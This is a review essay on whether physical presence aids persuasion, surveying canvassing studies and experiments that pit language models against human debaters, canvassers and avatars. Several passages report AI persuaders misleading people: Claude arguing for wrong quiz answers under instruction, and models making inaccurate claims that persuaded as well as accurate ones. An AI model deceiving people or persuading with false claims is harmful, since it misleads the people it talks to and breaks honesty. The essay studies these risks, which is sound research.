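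Wittenberg and colleagues call video's persuasive advantage over text minimal. It is small in absolute terms, but so were the effects of the transcripts. Compared with seeing nothing, reading them moved attitudes by only 0.07 standard deviations for the advertisements and 0.14 for the COVID-19 clips. For the advertisements, adding video's advantage to the transcripts' effect gives a total of about 0.15, roughly double the effect of text. Wittenberg and colleagues acknowledge that as much as half of video's effect came from something other than the information in it. They also think they may have overestimated video's advantage, because a transcript with stage directions is dull and a good opinion piece might be more persuasive. The videos were also recordings, so nobody in them could respond to the viewer.

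If bodily cues do help, the voice may supply most of the benefit. In *The Humanizing Voice*, Schroeder, Kardas and Epley (2017) studied how people judge the minds of those who disagree with them. In their first experiment, six people with strong views on abortion, the war in Afghanistan or music explained their views on camera, and 297 online participants watched one of the videos, heard only the sound or read a transcript. Participants rated the speaker on traits such as rationality and refinement, from −3 (much less than the average person) to 3 (much more). They gave speakers they disagreed with an average of 0.06 after reading the transcript, 0.63 after hearing the voice and 0.82 after both hearing the voice and seeing the face. The gain from hearing the voice was clear, but the further gain from seeing the face was small enough to be due to chance.

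People can think better of an opponent's mind without agreeing with them, but Schroeder and colleagues also measured persuasion in their second experiment, run during the 2016 presidential primaries with eight speakers and 607 participants. On a scale from 0 to 6, people who disagreed with the speaker scored 2.49 for persuasion when they heard the speaker and 2.10 when they read the words, a difference of 0.29 standard deviations. Across all participants, video was barely more persuasive than audio alone (2.77 against 2.73). Transcripts and text the speakers had written to be read were about equally persuasive, which addresses the concern that using transcripts puts written arguments at a disadvantage.

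That effect is larger than the one Wittenberg and colleagues found, but the measure is weaker. Schroeder and colleagues asked participants how much their beliefs had changed, rather than comparing their opinions before and after. They averaged the answers with ratings of how persuasive the message was, how hard the speaker had thought and how rational the speaker's beliefs were. The last two ratings nearly repeat the question about the speaker's mind. The researchers describe the result as preliminary.

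Vocal and visual cues may count for more when the audience is judging the speaker rather than a policy. In *The Sound of Intellect*, Schroeder and Epley found that professional recruiters thought job candidates more competent and intelligent when they heard a pitch than when they read it. Seeing the candidates as well did not improve these judgments further. Appearance did matter when James Druckman showed the 1960 Kennedy–Nixon debate to some people and played only the sound to others. *Is bad news on TV tickers good news* recounts that the viewers relied more on the candidates' personal traits. Nixon is supposed to have won the original debate on radio and lost it on television, but this is weak evidence because people chose whether to watch or listen. A candidate for office or a job therefore has more to lose by staying out of sight than someone arguing about the minimum wage.

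### On the doorstep and on the telephone

Political canvassing is the best place to look for lasting changes of opinion among people who did not ask for the conversation. In Miami, *Durably reducing transphobia* (Broockman and Kalla, 2016) tested whether a visit of about ten minutes could reduce prejudice against transgender people. One of the organisations involved had also done the canvassing for a study on same-sex marriage by Michael LaCour and Donald Green, which *Science* had recently retracted.

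Broockman and Kalla recruited 1,825 voters for what looked like an unrelated series of online surveys, then randomly assigned them to a conversation about transgender people or one about recycling. Fifty-six canvassers reached 501 of these voters at the door. They asked the first group to describe a time when others had judged them for being different, and then to compare it with what transgender people go through. In later surveys, that group felt about 10 points warmer towards transgender people on a 0–100 scale than the recycling group did, and the difference was still there after three months.

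The change also seemed to be more than politeness. The surveys arrived by email and seemed unrelated to the visit. Six weeks after the visit, the voters watched a real attack advertisement. It lowered support for an anti-discrimination law in both groups, but those who had talked about transgender people remained 0.40 points more supportive on a scale from −3 to 3. Both transgender and other canvassers succeeded, so voters did not need to meet a transgender person for their feelings to change.

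This experiment shows that a visit can change attitudes, but not that a visit is necessary, because both groups were visited. *Reducing exclusionary attitudes through interpersonal conversation* (Kalla and Broockman, 2019) reports three field experiments covering 6,869 voters in seven places. One of them shows that presence is not enough. Canvassers tried to persuade two groups of voters in person about unauthorised immigrants. They gave one group only arguments and corrections of common misconceptions. With the other, they also exchanged personal stories and listened without judging. The arguments alone had no detectable effect (0.02 standard deviations), while the version with stories had an effect of 0.08, averaged over surveys that ended about four and a half months after the visit.

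The visits with stories lasted 11 minutes and those without lasted 5, but the extra time is probably not the explanation. In the second experiment, which was about transgender people, some canvassers showed a video of a transgender woman describing an incident in a restaurant and told no stories of their own. These visits were shorter than the ones in which canvassers and voters also swapped stories, but both kinds had an effect of 0.08.

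In the third experiment, canvassers phoned 2,637 people in the same four cities as the second experiment, asked for the same kinds of stories and measured attitudes with the same questions. The effect was 0.04, half of what canvassers had achieved at the door.

That figure averages over everyone who answered and gave their name, including people who then hung up. Kalla and Broockman also estimated the effect on those who stayed at least until the canvasser asked for their view of the policy. On this measure the effect was 0.08 by phone and 0.10 at the door. Dividing the first measure by the second gives the approximate share of people who stayed that long:

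- at the door, 0.08 / 0.10 = 80%
- by phone, 0.04 / 0.08 = 50%

Canvassers seem to have been less effective by telephone than in person mainly because people could end the conversation more easily. Once people were talking, canvassers did nearly as well by telephone as in person.

This comparison is suggestive at best. Kalla and Broockman did not randomly assign people to visits or calls. The people they phoned either lived outside the area the canvassers covered or belonged to households the canvassers had never reached. The calls were also shorter than the visits, averaging 6.6 minutes, and could not include the video. The gap between 0.08 and 0.04 is small enough to be due to chance. The reduction in prejudice after the calls was no smaller at one month than at one week, but the surveys stopped then, so nobody knows whether it would have lasted as long as the effects of the visits about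 immigration.

All of these effects are modest. The later visits had about half the effect of those in Miami, a difference Kalla and Broockman attribute to less experienced organisations. Even so, the later visits did better than most political canvassing. In an earlier review of 49 field experiments, Kalla and Broockman had found that contact from campaigns in general elections, including in-person visits, had on average no effect on which candidate people chose.

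### Being liked without being more persuasive

Presence could help indirectly, by making the persuader seem warm and attentive. Santoro, Broockman, Kalla and colleagues (2025), in *Listen for a change*, tested whether that warmth changes minds. Trained professional canvassers held video calls of about ten minutes with 1,485 Americans about unauthorised immigration. The researchers randomly assigned whether the canvasser told a persuasive story about an undocumented immigrant and, separately, whether the canvasser listened attentively and without judgement. They could therefore measure the effect of listening with and without the story.

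The canvasser's story reduced prejudice and changed views on policy, and the effects lasted at least five weeks. Good listening made people think better of the canvasser and think harder about the issue, but it did not make the story more persuasive. This result is hard to reconcile with the elaboration likelihood model, which predicts that harder thinking makes a good case more effective, and with the idea that people are persuaded by those they like.

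Other experiments on listening have had mixed results. Itzchakov, Navon and colleagues (2025), in *Harmony in Political Discourse*, found that listening made people more open to their political opponents without changing their political attitudes. In *Listening to understand*, which covers four experiments, three of them with live conversations, people who had a good listener ended up with less extreme attitudes. That shift might help a persuader facing a hardened opponent, though it falls short of adopting the listener's view.

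*Listen for a change* does not measure what video adds, since every participant saw a face. It does weaken one argument for the importance of the body, that people are more persuaded by persuaders they like more. The part that worked was a story, which can also be written down. Kalla and Broockman (2023), in *Which Narrative Strategies Durably Reduce Prejudice*, similarly found support for "perspective-getting", in which people hear about the experiences of someone from the group in question.

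### Does presence help requests more than opinions?

The table includes studies of both requests and opinions. For the opinion studies, each figure is the total effect compared with a group that did not receive the persuasive message. The last column is the result for the channel with more bodily cues divided by the result for the other channel.

| Study | Channels | Outcome | More cues | Fewer cues | Ratio |
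|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Roghanizad and Bohns, questionnaire | In person, email | Share who complied | 72% | 2% | 34 |
| Roghanizad and Bohns, proofreading | In person, email | Share who agreed | 78% | 35% | 2.2 |
| Wittenberg and colleagues, advertisements | Video, transcript | Attitude, in standard deviations | 0.15 | 0.07 | 2.1 |
| Wittenberg and colleagues, COVID-19 | Video, transcript | Attitude, in standard deviations | 0.25 | 0.14 | 1.8 |
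| Kalla and Broockman, people who stayed | Door, telephone | Attitude, in standard deviations | 0.10 | 0.08 | 1.25 |

In absolute terms, presence matters much more for requests than for opinions. Asking in person won over an extra 43 people in every hundred for the proofreading task, while video moved attitudes by only about a tenth of a standard deviation more than text did. In relative terms the effects are similar, since extra cues roughly doubled the persuader's success with both the request and the video messages. This comparison excludes the questionnaire, where unread emails probably account for much of the gap. Presence may look unimportant for opinions partly because brief messages barely change opinions in any channel.

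Which measure is better depends on the question. A campaign manager deciding whether to pay for video cares about the absolute gain. Someone asking how much having only text limits a persuader should also care about the ratio. But a small absolute gap is easier to make up in other ways, such as with a better story, than a gap of 43 percentage points.

The two kinds of study also differ in the channels they compared and in how people responded. The request studies compared asking in person with asking by email, which are near opposite ends of the range of channels. The opinion studies compared more similar channels, such as a visit and a phone call, or used recordings. The strangers on campus answered the requester face to face, while the voters filled in their surveys in private, days or months after the canvasser had left. If Broockman and Kalla had asked voters for their opinion on the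 doorstep, presence might have looked much more powerful, but the answers would have been less reliable evidence of what the voters thought.

Election campaigns provide a fairer comparison because the same kind of visit can try to prompt an action or change an opinion. Visits reliably get more people to vote but usually fail to change whom they vote for. This supports the idea that presence is better at prompting action than at changing minds. However, most people already think they should vote, so a canvasser who encourages them to vote is only asking them to act on a view they hold.

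Rosanna Guadagno and Robert Cialdini (2002) compared arguing for an opinion in person with arguing for the same opinion by email, which the larger studies did not do. In their experiments with students, women agreed with the message less when it came by email, while the channel made no difference for men. Small studies that find an effect in only one sex are a weak basis for a general rule, but they don't support the view that physical presence has no effect on opinions.

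People are more likely to grant small favours when asked in person, though the 34-fold figure exaggerates the advantage. The evidence that presence adds little to a change of opinion is reasonably good for the step from voice to video and tentative for the step from telephone to doorstep. It is too thin to support that claim for the step from text to the same room, which matters most here. The professional canvassers who lost to AI in the contests run by Hackenburg and colleagues were typing, and how much better they would have done on a doorstep is unknown. A good test would randomly assign the same canvassers to visit, phone or message similar people, and would measure both what those people later believed and whether they did what the canvasser asked.

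## Text-only language models against human persuaders

In early studies, text-only models and human persuaders were about equally persuasive. In more recent studies, the models have tended to be more persuasive, and in the largest set of experiments they outperformed every group of human persuaders the researchers recruited, including champion debaters. Much of their advantage seems to come from how much they can write in a few minutes.

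### Early contests ended level

In 2023 Huang and Wang pooled 121 randomised experiments that compared AI and human communicators. *Can AI Generate Useful Messages for Smoking Cessation Campaigns?* reports their finding that the two were equally good at changing attitudes and behaviour, but AI was worse at changing intentions. Given the date, few of the AI systems can have been modern language models. In *LLM-generated messages can persuade humans on policy issues*, Bai, Voelkel and colleagues (2025) tested the older language models GPT-3 and GPT-3.5. Messages from these models shifted readers' attitudes even on polarised policies such as an assault weapons ban.

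Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2025), in *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*, studied live debates rather than single messages. They matched people online with either another person or OpenAI's GPT-4, and gave each side a position to defend on a question such as whether students should have to wear school uniforms. Participants debated for ten minutes and rated their agreement with the proposition from 1 to 5 before and after the debate. In half of the conditions, the opponent received six facts about the participant, including age, education and political affiliation.

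Without those facts, GPT-4 did about as well as people did. With them, the odds that participants would end up agreeing more with their opponent were 81% higher than in ordinary debates between two people. Leaving ties aside, GPT-4 was the more persuasive opponent in

1.81 / (1 + 1.81) = 64% of comparisons.

The original article also reported that GPT-4 was significantly more persuasive with the personal facts than without them. Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2026) withdrew that result in *Author Correction* because of a calculation error. The corrected difference could plausibly be due to chance (P = 0.07), so the experiment doesn't establish that tailoring caused GPT-4's advantage.

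The researchers had also instructed GPT-4 to write only one or two sentences at each stage, so its human opponents wrote more than it did. Later experiments suggest that this limit was a large handicap.

*A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) pooled the direct comparisons between language models and people available by May 2025. Only seven papers met its criteria, with 12 comparisons and 17,422 participants. The average difference in persuasiveness was close to zero, at 0.02 standard deviations.

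That average combines very different kinds of comparisons. About three quarters of the variation in the results reflected real differences between studies rather than chance. Five of the 12 comparisons used GPT-3 or GPT-3.5, and seven tested a single message instead of a conversation. Nearly half of the participants were in comparisons between chatbots and campaign advertisements, which involved no live human persuader. The average fairly summarizes the literature at that time, but it is a poor guide to how a current model would do in a conversation.

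### A quiz with money at stake

*When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (Liu, Salvi and colleagues, 2025) describes a quiz that comes close to testing Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction about persuading people against their own interests. Quiz takers could earn money by choosing the right answer to each of ten two-choice questions. A chat partner argued for the right answer on some questions and for the wrong answer on others. The partner was either a person, who earned more for succeeding, or Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

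| | Questions answered correctly |
|---|---|
| Alone | 70% |
| Human argues for the right answer | 78% |
| Claude argues for the right answer | 82% |
| Human argues for the wrong answer | 62% |
| Claude argues for the wrong answer | 55% |

Claude's false arguments lowered people's accuracy by 15 points, about twice as much as the human persuaders' did. This is evidence only about deception. The human persuaders were ordinary online participants, so Narayanan and Kapoor could still argue that trained humans would have matched Claude.

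An earlier version of the paper was titled *Large Language Models Are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Human Persuaders*. The later title begins with "When", and a follow-up with the Chinese model DeepSeek v3 supports that qualification. DeepSeek was more persuasive than people when it argued for wrong answers, but not clearly so when it argued for right ones, or overall. This comparison is less secure than the one with Claude because the follow-up had no human persuaders, so Liu and colleagues used those from the first experiment.

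The models' advantage also shrank as the quiz went on, because they became less persuasive while the human persuaders did not. At the first question, people followed Claude's advice about 13 percentage points more often than a human's. That lead fell by about one point per question, to roughly 4 points by the tenth. DeepSeek's lead started at about 7 points and fell by 0.8 points per question, so it was gone by the end.

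Most of the decline came on questions where the model argued for the wrong answer. Once quiz takers had clearly seen through one of Claude's false arguments, the share who followed its advice fell from 72.6% to 60.5%. Seeing through a human persuader made almost no difference (60.0% before, 59.1% after). The researchers had told quiz takers only that their partner might be a person or an AI, so they may have guessed which it was or reacted to something in the writing. Either way, a model that repeatedly deceives the same person may lose more influence after being caught than a human does, even when both communicate only by text.

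### Debaters, canvassers and a £1 bonus

The quiz doesn't show whether skilled persuaders would do better. The best evidence on that question comes from four experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, who collected 18,978 conversations with 6,923 listeners between October 2025 and May 2026. The first three experiments were about UK policy proposals, and half of the conversations lasted 14 minutes or more. The AI persuaders, which included Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, were instructed to persuade by providing information.

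| Human persuaders | Number | Preparation | Their effect (points) | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random laypeople | 132 | None | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Selected laypeople | 87 | A tournament with about 13 practice conversations | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | Seven days' notice of the issues | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | About eight hours of paid research | 8.3 | 4.6 |
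| Elite debaters after coaching | 43 | About eight more hours with a coaching tool | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The researchers tried to give the humans a good chance against the AI. They found the selected laypeople by running a four-round tournament among 1,154 people. All the debaters had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. The debaters chose the issues that everyone argued about, and the best persuaders could win £1,000. The coaching tool let debaters practise against the AI that had beaten them and see what it would have written at any point in their old conversations.

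Across the first two experiments, no individual human had an estimated effect as large as the AI average of 13.9 points. The highest was 9.9 points, for a coached debater. Among listeners who initially opposed the proposal, 48% supported it after talking to AI, compared with 24–34% across the groups of human persuaders.

The canvassers are the group most relevant to the question of bodily presence, because they had held a median of about 10,000 conversations in their careers, presumably many of them face to face. When they had to type, they did no better than the tournament winners, who were not professional persuaders. Perhaps their skill depends on meeting people in person, or perhaps fundraising experience is of little use in an argument about government policy.

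The fourth experiment gave canvassers a more familiar task, raising money for charity. Hackenburg and colleagues recruited 18 canvassers from AppcoUK, a firm that had raised £824,297 for Save the Children between 2016 and 2023. After a text conversation with a canvasser or with Claude Opus 4.6, participants decided how much of their £1 bonus to give to the charity. On average, those who talked to a canvasser gave 6.6 pence more than the comparison group, and those who talked to Claude gave 21.3 pence more. Claude persuaded more people to give something, and the people who gave also gave more.

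This is a large effect on behaviour, though the sacrifice was easy. Claude also had instructions to explain what individual donations achieve, which had worked in earlier research, so part of its success may be due to those instructions. The canvassers, meanwhile, could not meet donors in person. If presence doubled their 6.6 pence, as it roughly doubled agreement in Roghanizad and Bohns's proofreading experiment, they would still be well behind Claude. But nobody knows whether that ratio applies to donations.

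The revised paper's title limits its claim to text-based dialogue. Hackenburg and colleagues add that their persuaders and listeners were strangers, and that a doctor or friend messaging someone they know may be more persuasive than either the AI or the human persuaders in the study. They also suggest that experienced salespeople, negotiators or politicians might do better than the people they recruited.

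### More claims in less time

The debaters in the first experiment wrote 54 words per message in about 95 seconds, while the AI models wrote 294 words in less than a second. To test whether these differences explained the AI's lead, Hackenburg and colleagues delayed the models' replies by about 92 seconds to match human speed and told them to aim for short messages. The models kept missing the target length, so the researchers adjusted the instruction each day until the average length came close to the debaters'.

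| Persuader | Words per message | Seconds per reply | Claims per conversation | Effect (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Debaters | 54 | 95 | About 3 | 8.3 |
| Coached debaters | 59 | 110 | Between 4 and 5 | 9.7 |
| AI at human length and speed | 55 | 92 | About 12 | About 9.7 |
| AI without limits | 294 | Under 1 | About 37 | 13.8 |

(The debaters' claim counts follow from the finding that coaching added about 1.6 claims, a rise of 54%.)

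When the researchers limited the length and speed of the AI's responses, it only tied with the coached debaters. Length and speed together can therefore account for the lead it had over them without those limits. The experiment doesn't show which mattered more, because the researchers changed both at once.

They think the longer messages worked because they contained more claims. The limits cut the number of fact-checkable claims the AI made per conversation from about 37 to about 12. Listeners' ratings fit this explanation. Their ratings of how strong the arguments were and how much they had learned each fell by about 12 points on a 0–100 scale, while their ratings of how far they felt understood and how much they enjoyed the conversation fell by only about half as much. Listeners also rated the limited AI 7.5 points more human-like even though it was less persuasive, which counts against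 the idea that models persuade people by seeming human.

Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, claim density accounted for 89% of the differences in persuasive effect. The relationship is logarithmic, so each doubling of the number of claims adds roughly the same amount. In the table, the effect rises by 5.5 points between 3 claims and 37, which is about 3.6 doublings, so each doubling adds roughly 1.5 points. Coaching raised the debaters' number of claims by about 0.6 of a doubling, which should add about 0.9 points. The measured gain was 1.0 point, too small to distinguish from zero in this experiment.

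The limited AI fits this line less well. It made four times as many claims as the uncoached debaters, or two doublings, so it should have reached 8.3 + (2 × 1.5) = 11.3 points, but it reached about 9.7. Each human claim may therefore have been slightly more persuasive. Hackenburg and colleagues estimated that humans were 1.4 points more persuasive than AI at equal numbers of claims, with a confidence interval from −0.1 to 3.0. Without the limited AI, the estimate was 0.9 points in AI's favour. Any human advantage is small and uncertain, and it can't come from bodily presence, because the humans also communicated only by text.

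The claims did not need to be true to persuade. The total number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims, and listeners were hardly more likely to suspect lying when a persuader made more false claims. A human speaker could exploit this too, but few humans can produce plausible claims as quickly as a language model.

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), an earlier study without human persuaders, supports this. It tested 19 models on 76,977 people in the UK. Telling a model to use facts and evidence raised its average effect from 8.3 to 10.6 points, more than any other strategy tested. Tailoring the message to the listener never added more than a point. The settings that made models more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate. When a newer version of GPT-4o was told to use facts, 62%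 of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. But telling a Llama model to invent information did not make it more persuasive, so the false claims seem to be a by-product of making so many claims rather than the reason people change their minds.

Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025) likewise found in *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* that models persuaded voters mainly with relevant facts and evidence. Vargiu and Nai (2025) describe the US experiment in *AI chatbots can persuade voters*. More than 2,300 people exchanged three rounds of messages with a model that supported Kamala Harris or Donald Trump, and support for the model's candidate rose by 2 to 3 points on a 0–100 scale. In Massachusetts, a similar conversation moved opinion on legalising psychedelics by 10 points or more, perhaps because people had thought less about that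 question than about Trump. In *Political persuasion by artificial intelligence*, a commentary on these two studies, Lisa Argyle calls AI effectively but not extraordinarily persuasive.

Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, found that instructing models to use information did not always make them more persuasive. The instruction helped Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Grok 4 but nearly halved GPT-5's effect, from 20.4 to 11.0 percentage points. Across the conversations, heavier use of sources and numbers was not associated with persuasion, while suggesting a concrete action was strongly associated with it. The study rated the prominence of evidence from 1 to 5 and did not count claims, so a conversation could score low on evidence and still make many claims. Still, the result is a reason not to assume that claim density predicts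 persuasion for every model.

Liu and colleagues offer another explanation, based on Claude's greater use of words of extreme certainty, such as "completely" and "totally", in their quiz. Use of these words was correlated with success. Hackenburg and colleagues found that their models used fewer such words than humans did, so this can't explain the models' lead in those contests. The quiz results also fit the volume explanation, because Claude wrote about 70 words per question and the human persuaders wrote 14. UBC Science's *Can AI persuade you to go vegan—or harm yourself?* (2025) describes another contest, in which GPT-4 wrote eight sentences for every two from the human persuaders. GPT-4's practical help, such as naming particular vegan brands, was one of the main reasons for its success. The humans were better at asking questions.

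Kalla and Broockman found that exchanging stories had an effect in door-to-door canvassing, while arguments and corrections had no detectable effect. Yet in the 2025 experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, models told to imitate this kind of canvassing were less persuasive than models simply told to be as persuasive as they could. One possible reason is that a canvasser has time for only a few arguments in five minutes, while a model can present dozens. Another is that the canvassers were trying to reduce prejudice, which researchers measured over months, whereas the models argued about policy and researchers measured the effect immediately. A third possibility is that a personal story works best when it comes from someone who has lived it, which a model can claim only by lying.

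If typing holds humans back, speaking should help them. The debaters wrote about 34 words per minute. People commonly speak at around 150, so in the time a debater took to type one reply, they could have said nearly 240 words, not far from the AI's 294. But people can read faster than anyone speaks, and a speaker still has to remember the facts. This advantage also has little to do with having a body, since speaking by telephone would provide it too.

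### Conversation or a single message

A book or leaflet can also contain many claims, so it is unclear whether being able to reply makes models more persuasive. The results of two studies seem to conflict on this.

In *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4 try to change the views of about 3,700 Americans on immigration or on teachers' political views in the classroom. Some participants read a single generic message, and others read one written for someone like them. Others had a six-turn conversation in which GPT-4 either argued directly or used motivational interviewing, a technique that draws reasons out of the listener. Most approaches moved attitudes by 2.5 to 4 points. Conversation did no better than the generic message, and motivational interviewing often did worst.

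In the 2025 experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, GPT-4o was 41% (2.9 points) more persuasive in conversation than in a 200-word message, and GPT-4.5 was 52% (3.6 points) more persuasive. These gains imply that the messages alone had effects of about 7 points.

The two results are less contradictory than they look. Argyle and colleagues designed their experiments to detect differences of about 1.5 to 2 points. If a single message moves people by 3 points, a gain of 41% is only

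0.41 × 3 = 1.2 points,

and they could easily have missed it. A gain of 52% would be about 1.6 points, which is at the edge of what they could detect.

The content of the conversations may also have differed. Argyle and colleagues checked that the core arguments were much the same in the messages and the conversations, to isolate the effect of taking part. Their conversations lasted a few minutes at most, while those in the other study averaged nine minutes. If conversation helps mainly by letting the model make more claims, it should add little when the arguments stay the same. The weak results for motivational interviewing, which supplied no new information, fit that explanation.

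Supporters of participatory sense-making would expect the back-and-forth of a conversation to matter in itself. The experiment that comes closest to separating the exchange from its content found no sign that it does, although Argyle and colleagues point out that talking face to face might involve social pressures that a chat window lacks.

### People argue back less with an AI

Listeners in the 2026 contests did not know whether they were talking to a person or an AI, and Hackenburg and colleagues did not ask them to guess. This makes the comparison cleaner, but people who take an AI for a person may give it some of the authority or sympathy they would give a person, so the result might change if they knew which they were talking to.

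People may be easier to persuade when they believe they are talking to an AI. *From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026) describes experiments in which people discussed matters of opinion, such as whether it is better to exercise in the morning or the evening. A language model wrote the replies in every conversation, but the researchers told some participants that they were talking to another person. Those who believed they were talking to an AI argued back less and changed their minds more.

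Tomaino attributes this to people's beliefs about AI. In pilot studies, participants rated AI as harder to persuade than a person, and many said that it couldn't really hold an opinion or that its position was fixed in advance. Arguing with it therefore seemed pointless, so people stopped defending their own position and became easier to persuade. Most theories that bodily presence aids persuasion assume the opposite, that listeners are more open to someone they recognise as another person.

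In the debates run by Salvi and colleagues, participants who thought their opponent was an AI also moved further towards its side, but they may have inferred that it was an AI because its arguments were so good. Participants in the experiments by Lin and colleagues knew that an AI would try to persuade them (Nature Asia, 2025), and it still persuaded them.

The effect probably depends on what people think of the AI. In *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*, ChatGPT tried to talk people out of misconceptions about economics and was less persuasive when they saw it as politically biased. On a mild subject such as exercise times, people may put up little resistance to an AI they regard as neutral. They might resist a chatbot openly run by a political party much more.

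### How long the effects last

About a third of the shift in support for Harris or Trump remained a month later, according to Vargiu and Nai. In the 2025 experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, between 36% and 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained after a month.

The 2026 contests had a much longer follow-up. 2,782 of the listeners rated the same policies again in September 2026, in most cases about ten months after the conversation.

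| | Immediately afterwards | 5 to 10 months later |
|---|---|---|
| AI | 12.9 points | 1.9 points |
| Human persuaders | 7.3 points | 0.4 points |
| AI's lead | 5.6 points | 1.5 points |

The AI's remaining effect was small but detectable (confidence interval 0.4 to 3.3 points), while the human effect was indistinguishable from zero. In the donation study, listeners received a new £1 bonus about four and a half months later, and neither Claude nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on how much of it the listeners gave.

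The AI's effects did not fade faster than the human persuaders' effects. Under the elaboration likelihood model, they should have if listeners had only been impressed by the number of claims, so this is some evidence that listeners took in what the AI told them. It also makes it less likely that listeners were only being polite to the researchers.

The human persuaders did poorly compared with the doorstep canvassers in Miami, whose conversations of about ten minutes still had an effect of roughly 10 points after three months. Presence may not explain the difference, because the Miami canvassers also worked on feelings towards a group of people and used a method designed to have a lasting effect, and the follow-up came after three months instead of ten. A body might make the most difference to how long persuasion lasts, but no experiment has tested whether the same conversation has a longer-lasting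 effect in person than in text.

Many people talk to a chatbot every day, and repeated conversations could renew a persuasive effect that would otherwise fade, but it is unknown whether they do. The quiz takers grew more resistant over ten questions, but mostly because the model was misleading them. *LLMs can persuade only psychologically susceptible humans on societal issues* (2026) reports that people's convictions changed slowly even after repeated exposure to AI arguments. People who trusted AI more were also more open to changing their opinions.

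### Chatbots against people on video

In all the contests so far, the human persuader could not be seen or heard. Chen and colleagues come closer to comparing a text-only model with a person who has bodily cues. They randomly assigned Americans to watch a video of a human advocate, chat with an AI, or watch something unrelated. Both the advocate and the AI argued that immigrants without legal status should be eligible for in-state tuition at public colleges. The video raised support for the policy by 13.5 percentage points, and the AI chats raised it by 20.3.

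The experiment can't isolate the effect of the advocate's face and voice, because the video and the chatbots also differed in length and interactivity. The video lasted 30 to 60 seconds, long enough for perhaps 150 words, while the chatbots typically wrote about 600. The chatbots could also answer objections, which a recording can't do. More words and more interaction may both increase persuasion, so the advocate's face and voice may have helped a good deal without making up for the difference in length.

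The comparison on the second topic, the minimum wage, is even less informative. A technical fault replaced the human video with a blank page, so Chen and colleagues took the figure for human persuasion from an earlier experiment. After they adjusted for differences between the two groups of participants, that figure was 5.9 points, compared with 13.6 for the chatbots.

The comparison can help a campaign choose between short advertisements and chatbots, provided it can get people to talk to the chatbot. To test whether lacking a body limits persuasion, a fairer comparison would be with a person who talks to the listener live for as long as the chatbot does. The canvassers in *Listen for a change* did this by video call, but that experiment included no AI.

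## Language models with a voice, a face or a robot body

The language models that were more persuasive than debaters and canvassers had neither a voice nor a face. If bodily cues help persuaders, imitating those cues might make such models even more persuasive. Several research groups have tested this by varying how an AI persuader communicates, with mixed results. In the largest comparison, speaking avatars steered people's choices of groceries and toiletries more effectively than a text chatbot did. A much smaller trial found no reliable difference between text, voice and a moving face. Some of the biggest experiments with AI voices can't show whether a voice makes AI more persuasive than text because they had no text group.

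### A talking whale against a text chatbot

In *Whale You Go Green?*, Poonsiriwong and Pataranutaporn (2026) randomly assigned 576 Americans to six groups. Four groups each spoke with a different avatar about sustainability for at least five minutes: a beluga whale, a likeness of the activist Greta Thunberg, a likeness of the actor Emma Watson, or an ordinary, unnamed woman. The fifth group used a text chatbot, and the sixth had no conversation.

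Before and after, participants chose between two products in each of four categories: fruit, snacks, soap and shampoo. The two products cost the same, but one had less packaging. The score was the number of low-packaging choices, from 0 to 4. They also answered a questionnaire about their general environmental attitudes, scored from 1 to 7.

| Group | Choices, compared with no conversation | Choices, compared with the chatbot | Attitudes, compared with no conversation | Choices two months later, compared with no conversation |
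|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whale | +0.49* | +0.51* | +0.36* | +0.66* |
| Greta Thunberg | +0.61* | +0.60* | +0.22 | +0.45 |
| Emma Watson | +0.48* | +0.50* | +0.14 | +0.29 |
| Ordinary woman | +0.40* | +0.40* | +0.06 | +0.26 |
| Text chatbot | 0.00 | | −0.05 | −0.05 |

(An asterisk marks a difference that stayed statistically significant after correction for the number of tests.)

Comparing the ordinary woman with the chatbot is the best test of bodily cues, because she had no fame or special story and worked from nearly the same instructions and facts. People who spoke with her made 0.40 more low-packaging choices out of four than people who typed to the chatbot, or one more in every ten. She and the chatbot both averaged 4.69 out of 7 for credibility, so her advantage probably didn't come from seeming more expert or trustworthy.

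Wider attitudes were harder to change, and only the whale did better than no conversation. The two celebrities also did better than the chatbot, but the ordinary woman did not. This suggests that the character mattered more for attitudes than the voice and picture did. The whale described changes in the Arctic as something happening to its own home and pod, and stories of this kind have also helped human canvassers. A chatbot could tell the same story in text, but the trial did not test this.

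The trial can't show which cue affected participants' choices, because the avatars had both a picture and a synthetic voice, and participants spoke to them instead of typing. The pictures were still images, so the avatars mostly added speech, and the trial provides little evidence about gaze, gesture or a moving face. Speaking may also have affected the participants, since someone who says out loud that they'll buy refills might feel more bound by it than someone who types it.

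Participants didn't buy or receive any of the products they chose, and the greener option was never more expensive. When Poonsiriwong and Pataranutaporn asked participants how much of a study bonus they would pledge to a climate cause, no group's pledges differed reliably from those of the group that had no conversation. The avatars didn't change support for climate policy either. Even the group that had no conversation made 0.57 more low-packaging choices the second time, so taking the test twice affects the answers. People who have just spent five minutes discussing packaging may also guess which answer the researchers want, perhaps more so after a spoken conversation than a typed one.

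The text chatbot had no effect on choices, which is odd given how well text-only models did in the political contests. The instructions may explain this. All five AI persuaders could bring up a comparison with refills once, but were to give other figures only if asked, and they had to keep their turns short. A test of social cues needs equal access to facts, but these rules also took away the main strength of a text model, its claim density. The trial shows that a voice and a picture can help a persuader that offers few facts, but not that a speaking avatar would beat a text model with no limit on how much it can write.

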